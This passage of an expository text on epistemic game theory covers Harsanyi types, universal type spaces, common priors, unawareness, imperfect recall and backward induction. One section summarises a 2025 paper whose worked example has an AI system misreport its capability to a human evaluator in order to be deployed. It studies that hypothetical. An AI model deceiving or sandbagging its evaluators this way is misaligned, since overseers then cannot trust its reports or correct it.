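The induction also depends on many steps of reasoning about rationality. Ann's decision on an ordinary day requires only that she is rational, and Bob's decision at 0 requires that he also believes this about her. Ann's decision at 1 requires a third step, and Bob's at 1 requires a fourth. Only 22 per cent of subjects in Kneeland's ring games reached the fourth step, so it is doubtful that real players with 5 on their screens would hold. Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical. If players' beliefs about each other's rationality extend through fewer levels than their knowledge about the day, the induction stops and going may be sensible.

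The tree represents knowledge about knowledge well here because everything the players are unsure of at the start results from a chance move with known odds. Anyone can use the tree to calculate what Ann thinks Bob thinks at any screen number. The tree still does not record whether Ann believes Bob is rational, so the induction needs a separate assumption about that.

### Turning unknown payoffs into a chance move

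Ann and Bob know each other's payoffs on either kind of day. Real competitors often do not, and Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought this was why theorists had made so little progress with such cases. A firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival's payoffs to be, what it expects the rival to expect about its own payoffs, and so on forever. With *n* players, each has *n* − 1 expectations at the first level and (*n* − 1)² at the second. Harsanyi called a model that includes all these expectations a sequential-expectations model, and wanted to avoid using one.

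Harsanyi began by reducing all ignorance about a game to ignorance about payoffs. Suppose a general does not know how many guns the enemy has. The modeller can let the enemy fire any number of guns, but leave the general unsure whether firing the larger numbers would give the enemy a payoff so low that he would never do it. A player may also not know whether another player has learned of some event. Harsanyi treated this as doubt about whether the other player has the option of a strategy that depends on the event, and doubt about options can be turned into doubt about payoffs in the same way.

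Harsanyi then replaced the unknown payoffs with chance moves. In his example, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Before the game starts, chance determines each firm's costs and how much each learns about the other's. Each firm sees the results that concern itself, and both know the joint probabilities of all four results. Both firms now know what game they are playing and are unsure only about what chance did, which information sets can represent. Harsanyi called a firm's private combination of costs and information its type, and said one could equally imagine chance drawing each firm from a population of possible firms.

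To apply the method to the exam game, suppose the student doesn't know how much the professor minds writing a second version. With probability 0.7 the professor minds by 1, as before, and with probability 0.3 he minds by 4. The modeller adds an opening chance move that only the professor sees, so the student's loop now holds four nodes. A professor who minds by 4 always prints identical versions, since he loses only 3 when the student copies successfully. In equilibrium, the student must again give identical versions a probability of one half. The type who minds by 4 contributes 0.3 of this, so the other type must contribute 0.2 by printing identical versions with probability 2/7. The student still copies a third of the time.

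### Types without a chance move

We can also define Harsanyi's types without the opening lottery. For two players, each unsure of a list of basic facts, a type space consists of a set of types for each player and a rule that gives every type a probability distribution over pairs of a basic fact and a type of the other player. In symbols, the rule for player *i* is a function from *Tᵢ* to Δ(*S₋ᵢ* × *T₋ᵢ*), where *Tᵢ* is her set of types, *S₋ᵢ* is the list of facts she is unsure of, *T₋ᵢ* is the other player's set of types, and Δ(*X*) is the set of all probability distributions over *X*.

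Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, gives an example with two types per player. It can be told as a story in which Ann and Bob have lost touch and each goes to either the park or the café. Each earns 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. For each player, the basic facts are the other player's choices.

| Type | Beliefs about the other player | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sure Ann | Certain that Bob goes to the park and is Doubtful Bob | Park |
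| Doubtful Ann | Certain that he is Sure Bob, and gives 0.3 to the park and 0.7 to the café | Café |
| Doubtful Bob | Gives 0.5 to Doubtful Ann at the park and 0.5 to Sure Ann at the café | Either |
| Sure Bob | Certain that Ann goes to the café and is Doubtful Ann | Café |

A player's belief hierarchy is the list of her beliefs about the facts, about the other player's beliefs about the facts, and so on. We can read Sure Ann's from the table. She is certain that Bob goes to the park. At the second level, she is certain that Bob thinks she is equally likely to go to the park or the café. At the third, she is certain that Bob thinks it equally likely that she is sure he goes to the park and that she gives probability 0.7 to his going to the café. The same four rows of the table determine her beliefs at every higher level, which is how Harsanyi's device avoids the regress.

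Because the facts here are strategies, the table also determines whether each player thinks the other is rational. Sure Ann is certain that Bob is rational, since he goes to the park and, as Doubtful Bob, has no reason to prefer the café. Doubtful Bob thinks Ann is irrational, because he thinks she is either at the park while mostly expecting him at the café, or at the café while certain that he is at the park. Either choice is a mistake given what she expects. Sure Ann is therefore also certain that Bob thinks she is irrational.

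These judgements need beliefs about pairs of choices and types, as Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015) show with a similar game in *Epistemic Game Theory*. Suppose Bob gives each of Ann's choices probability 0.5 and each of her types probability 0.5. These probabilities fit a belief that each type goes to the wrong place, as in the table. They also fit a belief that Sure Ann goes to the park and Doubtful Ann to the café, in which case Bob is certain that she is rational.

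Economists do not usually apply types to strategies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the standard study of games with incomplete information, players are unsure only about payoffs and take it for granted that the others choose optimally. Harsanyi and his successors adopted these conventions, but the formalism does not require them. Dekel and Siniscalchi add a further restriction by leaving out each player's beliefs about her own choices. They want every belief in the model to be one that an experimenter could in principle discover by offering bets, which is hard to do with a person's beliefs about her own behaviour.

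Theorists can translate between types and the state spaces of the previous section. To turn states into types, we treat each cell of a player's partition as a type. In the three-state model, the Bob who is sure of Left is one type and the Bob who thinks Ann tosses a coin is another, and each keeps the beliefs he had in his cell about Ann's move and Ann's cell. To turn types into states, we make a state for each combination of a strategy and a type for every player, and assume that a player cannot distinguish two states whenever her own strategy and type are the same in both. Tan and Werlang in 1992 and Brandenburger and Dekel in 1993 showed that the translation preserves assumptions about common knowledge.

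### Is the type space itself common knowledge?

The table contains only two types of Ann. Both types of Bob are certain that she is one of them, she is certain that he is certain of this, and so on. Nobody in the model considers it possible that Ann gives the café a probability of 0.6. The modeller's list of types therefore contains a strong assumption about shared beliefs that is easy to miss.

The remedy is to include every possible type. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir published the best-known construction in 1985, after earlier ones by Armbruster, Böge and Eisele. Siniscalchi follows the version by Brandenburger and Dekel, who begin with Harsanyi's regress and write down all possible hierarchies.

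Most of these hierarchies are inconsistent. A player's second-order belief covers both what Bob does and what Bob believes, so it implies a belief about what Bob does, which might contradict her first-order belief. A hierarchy is coherent if no level contradicts another in this way. Brandenburger and Dekel proved that coherent hierarchies correspond one-to-one with probability distributions over the basic facts and the other player's hierarchies.

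A coherent Ann may still give some probability to Bob being incoherent. Theorists therefore keep only the hierarchies of players who are coherent, are certain that the other is coherent, are certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Each of Ann's remaining hierarchies corresponds to one distribution over the facts and Bob's remaining hierarchies, so the collection is itself a type space, called the universal type space, in which each type is its own hierarchy. Every smaller type space fits inside it, including the one with two Anns.

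This mostly resolves the worry. A modeller who uses the universal type space assumes that the players agree on the list of basic facts and commonly believe that everyone's beliefs are coherent, but assumes nothing about which beliefs they hold. Using a smaller space adds an assumption, which the modeller should have a reason for making.

When knowledge is modelled without probabilities, the same remedy does not work for the state spaces of the previous section, where a modeller could always add one more state. Siniscalchi reports that Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet proved in 1998 that no partition model contains all the others. Later authors obtained such all-inclusive models for related, non-probabilistic structures by adding topological assumptions, which specify when two beliefs are close to each other. The success of the universal type space therefore depends partly on the mathematics of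 probability.

### A belief that no model can hold

Brandenburger returned to this question in 2006 with the logician Jerome Keisler. In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, they ask whether a model could contain every belief that Ann and Bob can express. They say that someone *assumes* a claim if it is her strongest belief, the one from which all her other beliefs follow. Their paradox arises when Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

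Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then his assumption, as she understands it, describes her correctly, so she should think it right. If she doesn't, then it describes her incorrectly, so she should think it wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so nobody can be in this situation, and every model lacks at least one belief that it would need to be complete.

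In Brandenburger and Keisler's models, each state of a player specifies which states of the other player she considers possible. A model is complete for a language if each player can assume every statement about the other that is expressible in the language and true in at least one state. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no model is complete for a language that contains first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". Every model has a state in which a player cannot assume a true statement from a list of six simple ones, such as "Bob rules out nothing" or "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong".

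How serious this is depends on whether the players reason in the same language as the theorist. Brandenburger and Keisler see no good reason to give the theorist a privileged position, and if the players have the same tools, there are statements they can think about but cannot assume. A weaker language avoids the problem. If it has "and", "or", "all", "some", belief and assumption, but no "not", then complete models exist. Theorists who need a complete model for their results, including results about surprising moves, effectively restrict the players' language in a similar way by making topological assumptions. This seems tolerable for most purposes, since the missing beliefs are rather strange, but it means that "all possible beliefs" always refers to all beliefs of a certain kind.

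### Where the prior comes from

Harsanyi's chance move required types, and it also required the players to share a common prior, as Nash equilibrium did with three players.

The four types in the park and café example cannot have a common prior. Doubtful Bob thinks there is an even chance that he faces Doubtful Ann, while Doubtful Ann is certain that she faces Sure Bob. A common prior would have to give the pairing of Doubtful Ann and Doubtful Bob positive probability to explain his belief, but zero probability to explain hers. No single lottery could therefore have produced these types, although the type space is well defined.

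Harsanyi knew about such cases and called them inconsistent. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, he showed that when a common prior exists, it is essentially unique, and argued that theorists should assume one exists unless they have special reasons not to.

A common prior is reasonable in the e-mail game, because chance determines what kind of day it is and Ann and Bob could have learned the odds from experience. But a firm that knows its own costs never waited for a lottery to assign them. The states in a model of such a firm are only a way of writing down belief hierarchies, and the prior describes a time before anyone had a type, which never existed. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, object that arguments for a common prior give "the artificially constructed states more meaning than they have".

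Betting offers a more practical way to look at the common prior assumption. Suppose Ann is certain that the café has closed, Bob is certain that it is open, and each knows the other's view. Both would bet on it at even odds, expecting to win. Dekel and Siniscalchi note that when people are unsure about outside facts like this one, having a common prior is equivalent to the absence of such bets. This makes the assumption look substantive, since people do bet against each other knowing that they disagree. They add that the connection needs a different interpretation when the players are unsure about each other's strategies.

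### Players who are in different games

Without a common prior, players may disagree about what game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) studies such disagreements with influence diagrams. These are graphs in which points represent chance events, decisions and payoffs, and arrows show what affects or informs what. The paper's example is a human evaluating an AI system.

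The system has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise. It reports high or low capability, and the evaluator decides whether to deploy it. The system earns 1 if she deploys it and −1 if she doesn't. The evaluator can see its real capability and is testing its honesty. She earns 1 for deploying a truthful system, loses 5 for deploying an untruthful one and earns 0 for deploying nothing. The system thinks it is in a different test, in which she can't see its capability, earns 1 for deploying a weak system and loses 5 for deploying a strong one. It also thinks that the rules of that test are common knowledge.

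A strong system would then report low capability, and the evaluator would see the lie and refuse to deploy it. Foxabbott and colleagues point out that this outcome is not an equilibrium of the real game or of the imagined one. A common prior cannot explain it either. The system gives the real game probability zero in every situation the model contains, so a shared prior would also have to give it probability zero. But the evaluator is certain of the real game.

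To represent this as a tree, they extend the information set. A player's *meta-information set* combines her beliefs with a collection of ordinary information sets, possibly from different trees, that look the same to her when she chooses. She chooses one action for the whole collection.

Nash equilibria still exist for such games under mild conditions, but some of them are strange. Suppose the system always reports low capability, and the evaluator deploys truthful systems in the real game and acts at random in the imagined one. This is an equilibrium because she is certain that the imagined game is not happening, so acting at random there does not lower her expected payoff. But the system believes she is in the imagined game, where deploying a system that always reports low capability would give her 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5, or 0.4 on average. It therefore believes it is facing someone irrational,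 and nothing explains why it should expect that.

Foxabbott and colleagues propose cutting the belief hierarchy off at some depth and working upward. At the bottom they suppose, for example, that the system thinks the evaluator expects honest reports. Such an evaluator would deploy any system that reports low capability, so the system always reports low. The real evaluator can work this out, so it checks the system's true capability and deploys the system only if the report is true. Each player's choice is now a best reply to its beliefs about the others. The weak point is the bottom level, where the modeller has to guess how a player behaves, with no further reasoning to support the guess.

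The method also requires each player to give positive probability to a game that contains whatever she ends up seeing. People often fail this requirement because some possibilities have never occurred to them. Theorists call this unawareness, which differs from giving something probability zero. A student who is certain that the professor has printed only one version of the exam can still say what he would do if there were two, but a student who has never thought of a second version cannot.

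Partitions cannot represent the second student, because players in a partition model always know what they do not know, and he has never considered whether the versions differ. A common solution uses several trees. The full tree contains the professor's choice between identical and different versions, and a smaller tree contains only identical versions. At both of his nodes in the full tree, the unaware student's information set is a single node in the smaller tree, so he copies, expecting an A.

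Unlike a player at an ordinary information set, the student can now be wrong about where he is, and he may realise this when he sees his neighbour's pink paper. The modeller must then decide which tree the student moves to and how likely the student thinks it is that the two versions differ.

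## A forgetful player who changes plan: knowledge of one's own strategy

Ann, Bob and the student each knew their own plan, though they could be wrong about each other. A game tree does not record whether a player remembers her plan. This rarely causes trouble if she has perfect recall, but Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe one-player games with imperfect recall in which it causes a great deal of trouble.

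In one game, chance goes left or right with equal probability, and the player sees which. She can then stop or continue. If she continues, she has to guess which way chance went, but by then she has forgotten. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) gives the payoffs as follows.

| Chance went | She stops | She continues and guesses left | She continues and guesses right |
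|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

In the tree, a loop surrounds the two nodes where she guesses, so any strategy must make the same guess at both. The best strategy, the Right plan, is to stop after left, continue after right, and guess right. Its payoff is 2 half the time and 4 half the time, for an expected payoff of 3. The Left plan continues only after left and guesses left, and its expected payoff is 2.5. Always stopping gives 2, and always continuing gives at most 0.5.

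Suppose she has adopted the Right plan and chance goes left. The plan tells her to stop for 2, but she could get 3 by continuing and guessing left, so she would like to switch to the Left plan. If chance goes right, she keeps the Right plan and gets 4. A player who switches this way averages 3.5, more than any strategy in the tree can give her. That should be impossible, since it requires her to guess left at one node and right at the other, and the loop means she cannot tell them apart.

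Her tastes have not changed, nothing unexpected has happened, and she has not left herself a note, because Piccione and Rubinstein assume that she has no outside memory aid. They call a plan time consistent if, at every information set the player reaches, she has no better plan for the rest of the game. The best plan is always time consistent when the player has perfect recall, but here it is not.

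### What a plan gives away

In *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997), Joseph Halpern argued that if the player remembers which plan she is using when she has to guess, she can work out which way chance went, which she was supposed to have forgotten. The Left plan stops after right, so if she is guessing under that plan, chance must have gone left. If she is guessing under the Right plan, chance must have gone right. Li and Wang agree that a player who remembers her strategy and her changes to it behaves like one with perfect recall.

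A player who sticks to the Right plan and remembers it is also certain that chance went right whenever she has to guess. She reasons about herself as Bob reasoned about Ann. In both cases, the player can tell the two nodes apart even though the tree puts them in the same information set. Switching adds a way to profit, because her plan then varies with chance's move.

A player who forgets her plan can sometimes reconstruct it. If she still knows the tree, she can work out that the Right plan is the only best plan and guess right. But then switching after left would lose her 6, because she would later reconstruct the Right plan and guess wrong. Halpern and Pass also consider a symmetric version, in which a correct guess pays 3 on either side and a wrong one loses 6. The Left and Right plans are then equally good, at 2.5 each, so a player who has forgotten which one she chose cannot reconstruct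 it. They suggest that a prudent player might stop both times and take the 2.

### Local states, runs and systems

Halpern's repair uses a framework that computer scientists developed for networks of communicating machines. In this framework, at each moment a player is in a local state, which contains all the information she has access to. A poker player's local state might contain her cards, the bets so far and whatever she knows about the others' strategies. If she is forgetful, some of the bets will be missing.

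The environment's state is everything relevant outside the players' heads. In a game this can be the sequence of moves so far, which identifies the node. The environment's state and all the players' local states make up the global state. A run lists the global state at time 0, time 1 and so on, so it describes one complete play, including what each player had in mind at every stage. A system is a set of runs. The system for bridge, for example, would be the set of all bridge games that could occur.

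In a system, the modeller derives information sets from players' local states instead of drawing them. A player cannot distinguish two moments, in the same run or in different runs, if her local state is the same at both. Knowledge then works as it does in a state space, with moments in place of states. Her strategy becomes a protocol, which assigns an action to each local state, so she must act the same way wherever her local state is the same.

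The table shows two ways to do this for the guessing game. The player starts with the Right plan, and in the last column she may switch to the Left plan after seeing chance go left.

| What has happened | Local state without a plan | Local state with her current plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance went left | Saw left | Saw left, Left plan |
| Chance went right | Saw right | Saw right, Right plan |
| Chance went left and she continued | Must guess | Must guess, Left plan |
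| Chance went right and she continued | Must guess | Must guess, Right plan |

In the middle column, the last two local states are identical, so the two nodes belong in one information set and she has to make the same guess at both. Switching doesn't help her, because she won't know she switched when she guesses, and she can average at most 3. In the last column, the two local states differ, so there is no reason to put the nodes in one information set, and she can average 3.5. She never wants to abandon her best plan in either model. That problem arises only when a modeller puts the nodes in one information set, as in the middle column, but lets the player reason as in the last.

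Halpern claims that the framework requires a modeller to decide whether the player may switch strategies and whether she remembers doing so. It does not determine which answer is right, and he admits that choosing local states can be difficult.

### Programs that test the player's own beliefs

A protocol has to list what the player does in each local state. Halpern and Yoram Moses looked for a way to describe behaviour without such a list. An ordinary program might make a machine acknowledge any message it receives. A knowledge-based program contains tests of what the machine knows or believes, such as "if you don't believe that Ann has the news, send it to her".

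In *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, Halpern and Moses write a knowledge-based program for a player in a game tree. The player considers each available move and makes it if she believes that she is about to make it and that her expected payoff would be no higher if she made any other move. To work out her payoff from another move, the modeller changes only her move at that point and leaves the rest of everyone's protocols as it was.

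This program cannot run by itself, because what a player believes depends on the system, and the system depends on what players do. Halpern and Moses therefore start with a protocol, generate its runs, and evaluate the program's tests in the resulting system. The protocol implements the program if the program then prescribes the same actions as the protocol. A program may have no such protocol, one, or several.

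In the guessing game, suppose that the local states do not contain the player's plan. The Right plan then implements the program. After left, she believes that continuing would lead her to guess right and lose 6, so she stops. The Left plan also implements the program, although it is worth only 2.5. After right, she believes that continuing would lead her to guess left and lose 2, so she stops there. If the local states do contain her plan, the program also allows her to continue both times and guess correctly. In each case the program requires only that she do the best she can given her beliefs. The differences come from what the modeller lets her remember and what she expects herself to do later.

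Halpern and Moses recover several standard solution concepts in the same way. In games where players choose whole strategies at once, a similar program yields Nash equilibrium if the players have a common prior that makes their choices independent, and the rationalizable strategies if their priors may differ.

### Can she switch if she can't remember?

In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997), Pierpaolo Battigalli doubts that the switch makes sense. He argues that part of having a plan is believing that you have followed it unless you notice otherwise. When the player has to guess, she cannot tell that she broke the Right plan by continuing after left, so she will assume that she kept to it, conclude that chance went right, and guess right. With the payoffs above, she would lose 6 by switching.

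The argument is stronger if the player is a team. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated a pair of bridge partners as a single forgetful player, since the two have the same interests but cannot see each other's cards. Suppose one partner sees chance's move, the other guesses it, and they have agreed on the Right plan. The second partner will take any decision to continue as a signal that chance went right, and the first has no way to announce a new plan.

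Battigalli therefore proposes a weaker test than time consistency. A player who reconsiders may change her current action and her intentions for positions that the original plan would never have reached. Everywhere else, she must expect to follow the plan. Every optimal plan passes this test, so the conflict disappears, but some inferior plans also pass, including the Left plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accept this for teams that cannot communicate in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, but point out that an order may get through when a description cannot. An officer in the field may be unable to explain the enemy's position to the artillery, yet able to tell them whether to fire. Likewise, a person may be unable to memorise a detailed report but able to remember what she decided after reading it. People often seem to remember things this way, which means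 that Battigalli's test cannot cover every case. Piccione and Rubinstein say that Halpern's was the only response that tried to enrich the model to deal with such questions.

Halpern and Pass hold that a player who can switch plans and remember the switch is playing "a different but related game", which they construct explicitly. Just after chance moves, the player has a small probability *e* of getting to reconsider, and she remembers anything she decides then. The tree now has separate nodes for guesses that follow a reconsideration. Her best plan is to use the Right plan if she doesn't get to reconsider and to guess correctly on both sides if she does. Its expected payoff is 3(1 − *e*) + 3.5*e*, or 3.05 if *e* is 0.1. Acting differently in the two cases is no more inconsistent than playing differently with different cards, because she remembers more in one case than in the other.

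### The absent-minded driver

The player in the guessing game could in principle work out her position from her plan, but the driver in Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example cannot. He is planning his trip home late at night. To get home, for a payoff of 4, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and if he misses both he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

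The driver's information set contains both junctions, although one comes after the other on the same road. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness. Kuhn's and Bonanno's definitions of a tree rule it out, but more recent work such as *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) allows it as a special kind of imperfect recall. The usual convention still applies, so the driver knows the layout of the road and is unsure only of where he is on it.

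A fixed plan cannot get him home. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by randomising at each junction. If he continues with probability *p*, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², which is highest when *p* is 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a coin once at the bar to choose between the two fixed plans would not help, since neither leads home. The two ways of randomising are therefore not equivalent here, as they are in Kuhn's result.

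Suppose he sets out with this plan and reaches a junction, as he knew he would. Let *a* be the probability he gives to its being the first. If he reconsiders *p* for the rest of the trip, his expected payoff is

*a*[4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*²] + (1 − *a*)[4(1 − *p*) + *p*].

For values of *a* above 3/7, his expected payoff is highest when *p* = (7*a* − 3)/(6*a*), which equals the original 2/3 only if *a* is 1. So he wants to change his plan unless he is certain that he is at the first junction.

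The information set does not give the driver a value for *a*. Bob's information set also lacked probabilities for its nodes, and an assessment supplied them. It is less clear how to assign these probabilities for the driver, because he can visit both nodes on a single trip. His plan takes him to the first junction with probability 1 and to the second with probability 2/3, and these add up to more than 1.

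Piccione and Rubinstein set *a* equal to a long-run frequency. If he made the trip many times, 3/5 of his arrivals at a junction would be at the first, so *a* is 3/5. They also find it reasonable to divide each trip equally between the junctions it includes. One trip in three ends at the first exit, and the other two include both junctions, so under this method *a* is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 2/3.

The argument against dividing up trips is that it exposes people to losing bets. Suppose chance sends a traveller down one of two roads with equal probability. The short road has one junction and the long road has two. The junctions all look alike, and he always continues. If he divides up trips, he gives the short road a probability of 1/2, so he will accept a bet that pays him $1.10 on the short road and costs him $1 on the long one. But if he is offered the bet at every junction, he loses $2 on the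 long road and an average of 45 cents per trip. With the frequency view, he would give the short road a probability of 1/3 and decline.

Halpern gave a different answer in 1997, assuming that the driver reconsiders only at his first opportunity, so *a* is 1 and he keeps his original plan. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the driver should then also draw a conclusion when he does not want to change. They ask why a driver who confirms his plan should rule out being at the second junction. In their later paper, Halpern and Pass instead set the numbers to 1 and 2/3. They interpret these as the chances of reaching each junction, which need not add up to 1.

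The driver's best choice also depends on whether he thinks he is deciding for both junctions or only for the one he is at. The table shows his best probability of continuing in each case, if he originally planned to continue with probability 2/3.

| Probability that this is the first junction | If he is deciding for both | If he is deciding only for this one |
|---|---|---|
| 3/5 | 1/3 | Any probability is equally good |
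| 2/3 | 5/12 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry defend the combination in the top right. They argue that the driver can determine his action only where he is, and must take his behaviour at the other junction as given. With *a* at 3/5, exiting gives him 4 with probability 2/5, or 1.6 on average. Continuing gives him 1 if he is at the second junction and an average of 2 if he is at the first, which also comes to 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein think this assumption is plausible but not required. They ask why he should treat a change of mind at one junction as no evidence about what he will do at the next, where he will face an identical situation.

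If he does think he is deciding for both junctions, and adjusts *a* to fit each new plan, his plan is stable only if he exits with probability 5/9. Judged from the bar, that plan has an expected payoff of about 1.19, less than the 1.25 he would get by tossing a coin at each junction. Itzhak Gilboa avoided the issue by replacing the driver with two agents, each equally likely to come first and neither controlling the other. The driver's best plan is an equilibrium of that game. But the game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which the real driver cannot achieve.

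Piccione and Rubinstein think it is obvious that the driver should commit to the plan he made at the bar. In their reply, they wrote that they were still confused about how to resolve the conflict and that such a decision can reasonably be analysed in several ways. The views differ as much on what the driver controls as on what he should believe, and the information set does not determine either.

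### Separating the rules from the player's memory

Like Li and Wang, Battigalli and Generoso (*Information Flows and Memory in Games*, 2022) treat memory as a property of the player rather than of the rules. They propose that a description of the rules should not depend on who is playing, just as a description of an auction does not depend on the bidders' tastes.

Their model therefore has two parts. The rules determine which messages each player receives after each move, and from each message she learns which actions she can take. During the game, she accumulates a stream of the messages she has received and the actions she has taken. Two positions are indistinguishable under the rules if they give her the same stream.

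The other part is memory. A memory correspondence lists, for each stream of messages a player might receive, the streams she cannot rule out afterwards. If her memory is perfect, the list contains only the true stream. A forgetful player might remember only the last few messages, or how often each message came but not the order. Battigalli and Generoso's one general restriction is that no player forgets the latest message, since otherwise she would not know which actions she can take. The positions she considers possible are those whose streams are on her list.

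A player may be unable to tell two nodes apart because of the game's rules or because of a poor memory. For example, Alice leaves home, cannot remember whether she locked the door, and must decide whether to go back. Her tree has the same shape as the exam student's, with two nodes in one information set. A better memory would not help the student, because nobody told him what the professor printed. Alice, however, has forgotten what she did herself. This could happen because she keeps only the latest message, or because she keeps every message but forgets her own actions.

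The same partition can also arise whether players remember past information themselves or the rules keep supplying it. Two chess players with excellent memories know every past move without a written record, and two forgetful players in a tournament know them too if they can read the official one. Battigalli and Generoso prove that any tree with perfect recall could have come from players with perfect memories, and that rules which keep repeating all past information produce perfect recall however bad the players' memories are. A modeller who sees only the partition therefore can't tell whether it depends on the players' memories or on the rules. The difference matters when designing an auction or an online platform, because the designer can change the reminders participants get but not how well they remember.

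Under the rules, the driver receives the same message, "You are at a crossing", at each junction. But his stream at the second junction also contains the first message and his decision to continue, so the rules do distinguish the junctions. The loop appears only when we add a memory that keeps just the latest message. The model can also represent a driver who would recognise the first junction but at the second is unsure which one he has reached. Piccione and Rubinstein mentioned that ordinary information sets cannot express this kind of forgetting, because they imply that a driver who confuses the second junction with the first also confuses the first with the second. But Battigalli and Generoso's lists contain possibilities without probabilities, so we cannot use them to choose between 3/5 and 2/3.

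In the guessing game, too, the player learns the outcome of the chance move under the rules, and the loop has to come from her memory. Her stream contains messages and actions, so it does not record her plan. To let her change plan, a modeller has to add switching to her list of actions, as Halpern recommends, and specify whether she remembers switching.

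## A game with every move visible: common knowledge of rationality

The forgetful player's troubles came from a loop in her tree, but the next game has no loops. Every information set holds a single node, so whoever is moving knows all the earlier moves. Theorists call this perfect information. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again, and at each move the player can stop the game or go on.

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
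|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at the first move | 2 | 2 |
| Bob stops at the second move | 1 | 1 |
| Ann stops at the third move | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

Halpern used this game in 2001 to present an argument by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Eric Pacuit and Olivier Roy (2012) work through it in lecture slides.

The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts at the last move and works towards the first. At the third move Ann gets 0 by stopping and 3 by going on, so she goes on. Given that choice, Bob gets 3 by going on at the second move and 1 by stopping, so he goes on too. At the first move Ann gets 2 by stopping and 3 by going on, so she goes on. Both players get 3, the best outcome for each.

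The method gives a single answer only if there are no payoff ties that matter. If Bob also earned 3 by stopping, he would have no reason to prefer either move, and Ann's best first move would depend on which one he picked. Most of the results below assume there are no such ties.

Each step of the solution depends on a belief. Bob should stop if he thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that Ann will give up her 3 at the end. Ann should stop if she thinks Bob is more likely than not to stop. Both players can see every move, but the tree doesn't record these beliefs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Backward Induction* identifies the method's assumption as common knowledge that each player will act rationally at every future node, "even if his rationality would imply that such a node will not be reached".

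Most of the disagreement is about common knowledge of rationality. Dekel and Gul list conclusions that appear to contradict each other. Some theorists found that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction, others that it is inconsistent in games like these, and others that the standard models are incomplete.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1994) proved in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, play follows backward induction. Apt and Simon (2022) give a compact version of his model and proof in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*.

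The model is a state space like the one for the hidden-move game. Each state specifies a full strategy for each player, so it determines what Bob would do at his node even if Ann stops at once. A player is rational at a node if she does not know of another strategy that would earn her more from that node on. She is rational at a state if she is rational at all her nodes, including those that play never reaches. Aumann calls this substantive rationality.

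A player fails the test only if some other strategy does better in every state she considers possible. Anyone who maximises expected payoff at every node passes it, so the theorem also covers such players.

The proof follows the steps of backward induction. Suppose rationality is common knowledge at some state. Only Ann's choice matters at the third node, and she knows her own strategy. If her strategy were to stop there, she would know that going on would earn her 3 instead of 0, and she would not be rational, so her strategy must be to go on.

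When rationality is common knowledge, every player knows that it is. It is therefore common knowledge at every state Bob considers possible, and the first step applies at all of them. So Bob knows that Ann would go on at the third node, and that going on would earn him 3 instead of the 1 he would get by stopping. He goes on too. By the same argument, Ann knows at the first node that Bob would go on, so she chooses between a certain 2 and a certain 3.

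In a longer game, the proof repeats the second step at each earlier node. Whoever moves there knows that everyone would make the backward-induction move at all later nodes, so she knows where each of her options leads. If there are no ties, one option is strictly best, and she would know if she were choosing a worse one.

Apt and Simon show that one can always build such a model with common knowledge of rationality from a single state in which everybody follows backward induction, so the theorem is not vacuous.

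In a three-move game, Ann has to be rational, know that Bob is rational, and know that he knows she is, but the players don't need full common knowledge of rationality. Fewer than half of the subjects in Kneeland's experiment reached this third order of rationality.

### Stalnaker's counter-model

Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, observed that game theorists' models include possibilities the players know will never occur, but that much of the reasoning about those possibilities is left to informal commentary. He wanted to put that reasoning into the model. When the model includes it, rational players may fail to reach the 3.

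Halpern's version of the argument has five states.

| State | Ann's first move | Bob's plan for the second move | Ann's plan for the third move | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | Stop | Go on | 2 |
| 2 | Go on | Stop | Go on | 1 |
| 3 | Go on | Stop | Stop | 1 |
| 4 | Go on | Go on | Go on | 3 |
| 5 | Go on | Go on | Stop | 0 |

Ann always knows the actual state. Bob does too, except that he cannot tell state 2 from state 3. Suppose the actual state is 1, where Ann stops at once because Bob would stop if she didn't.

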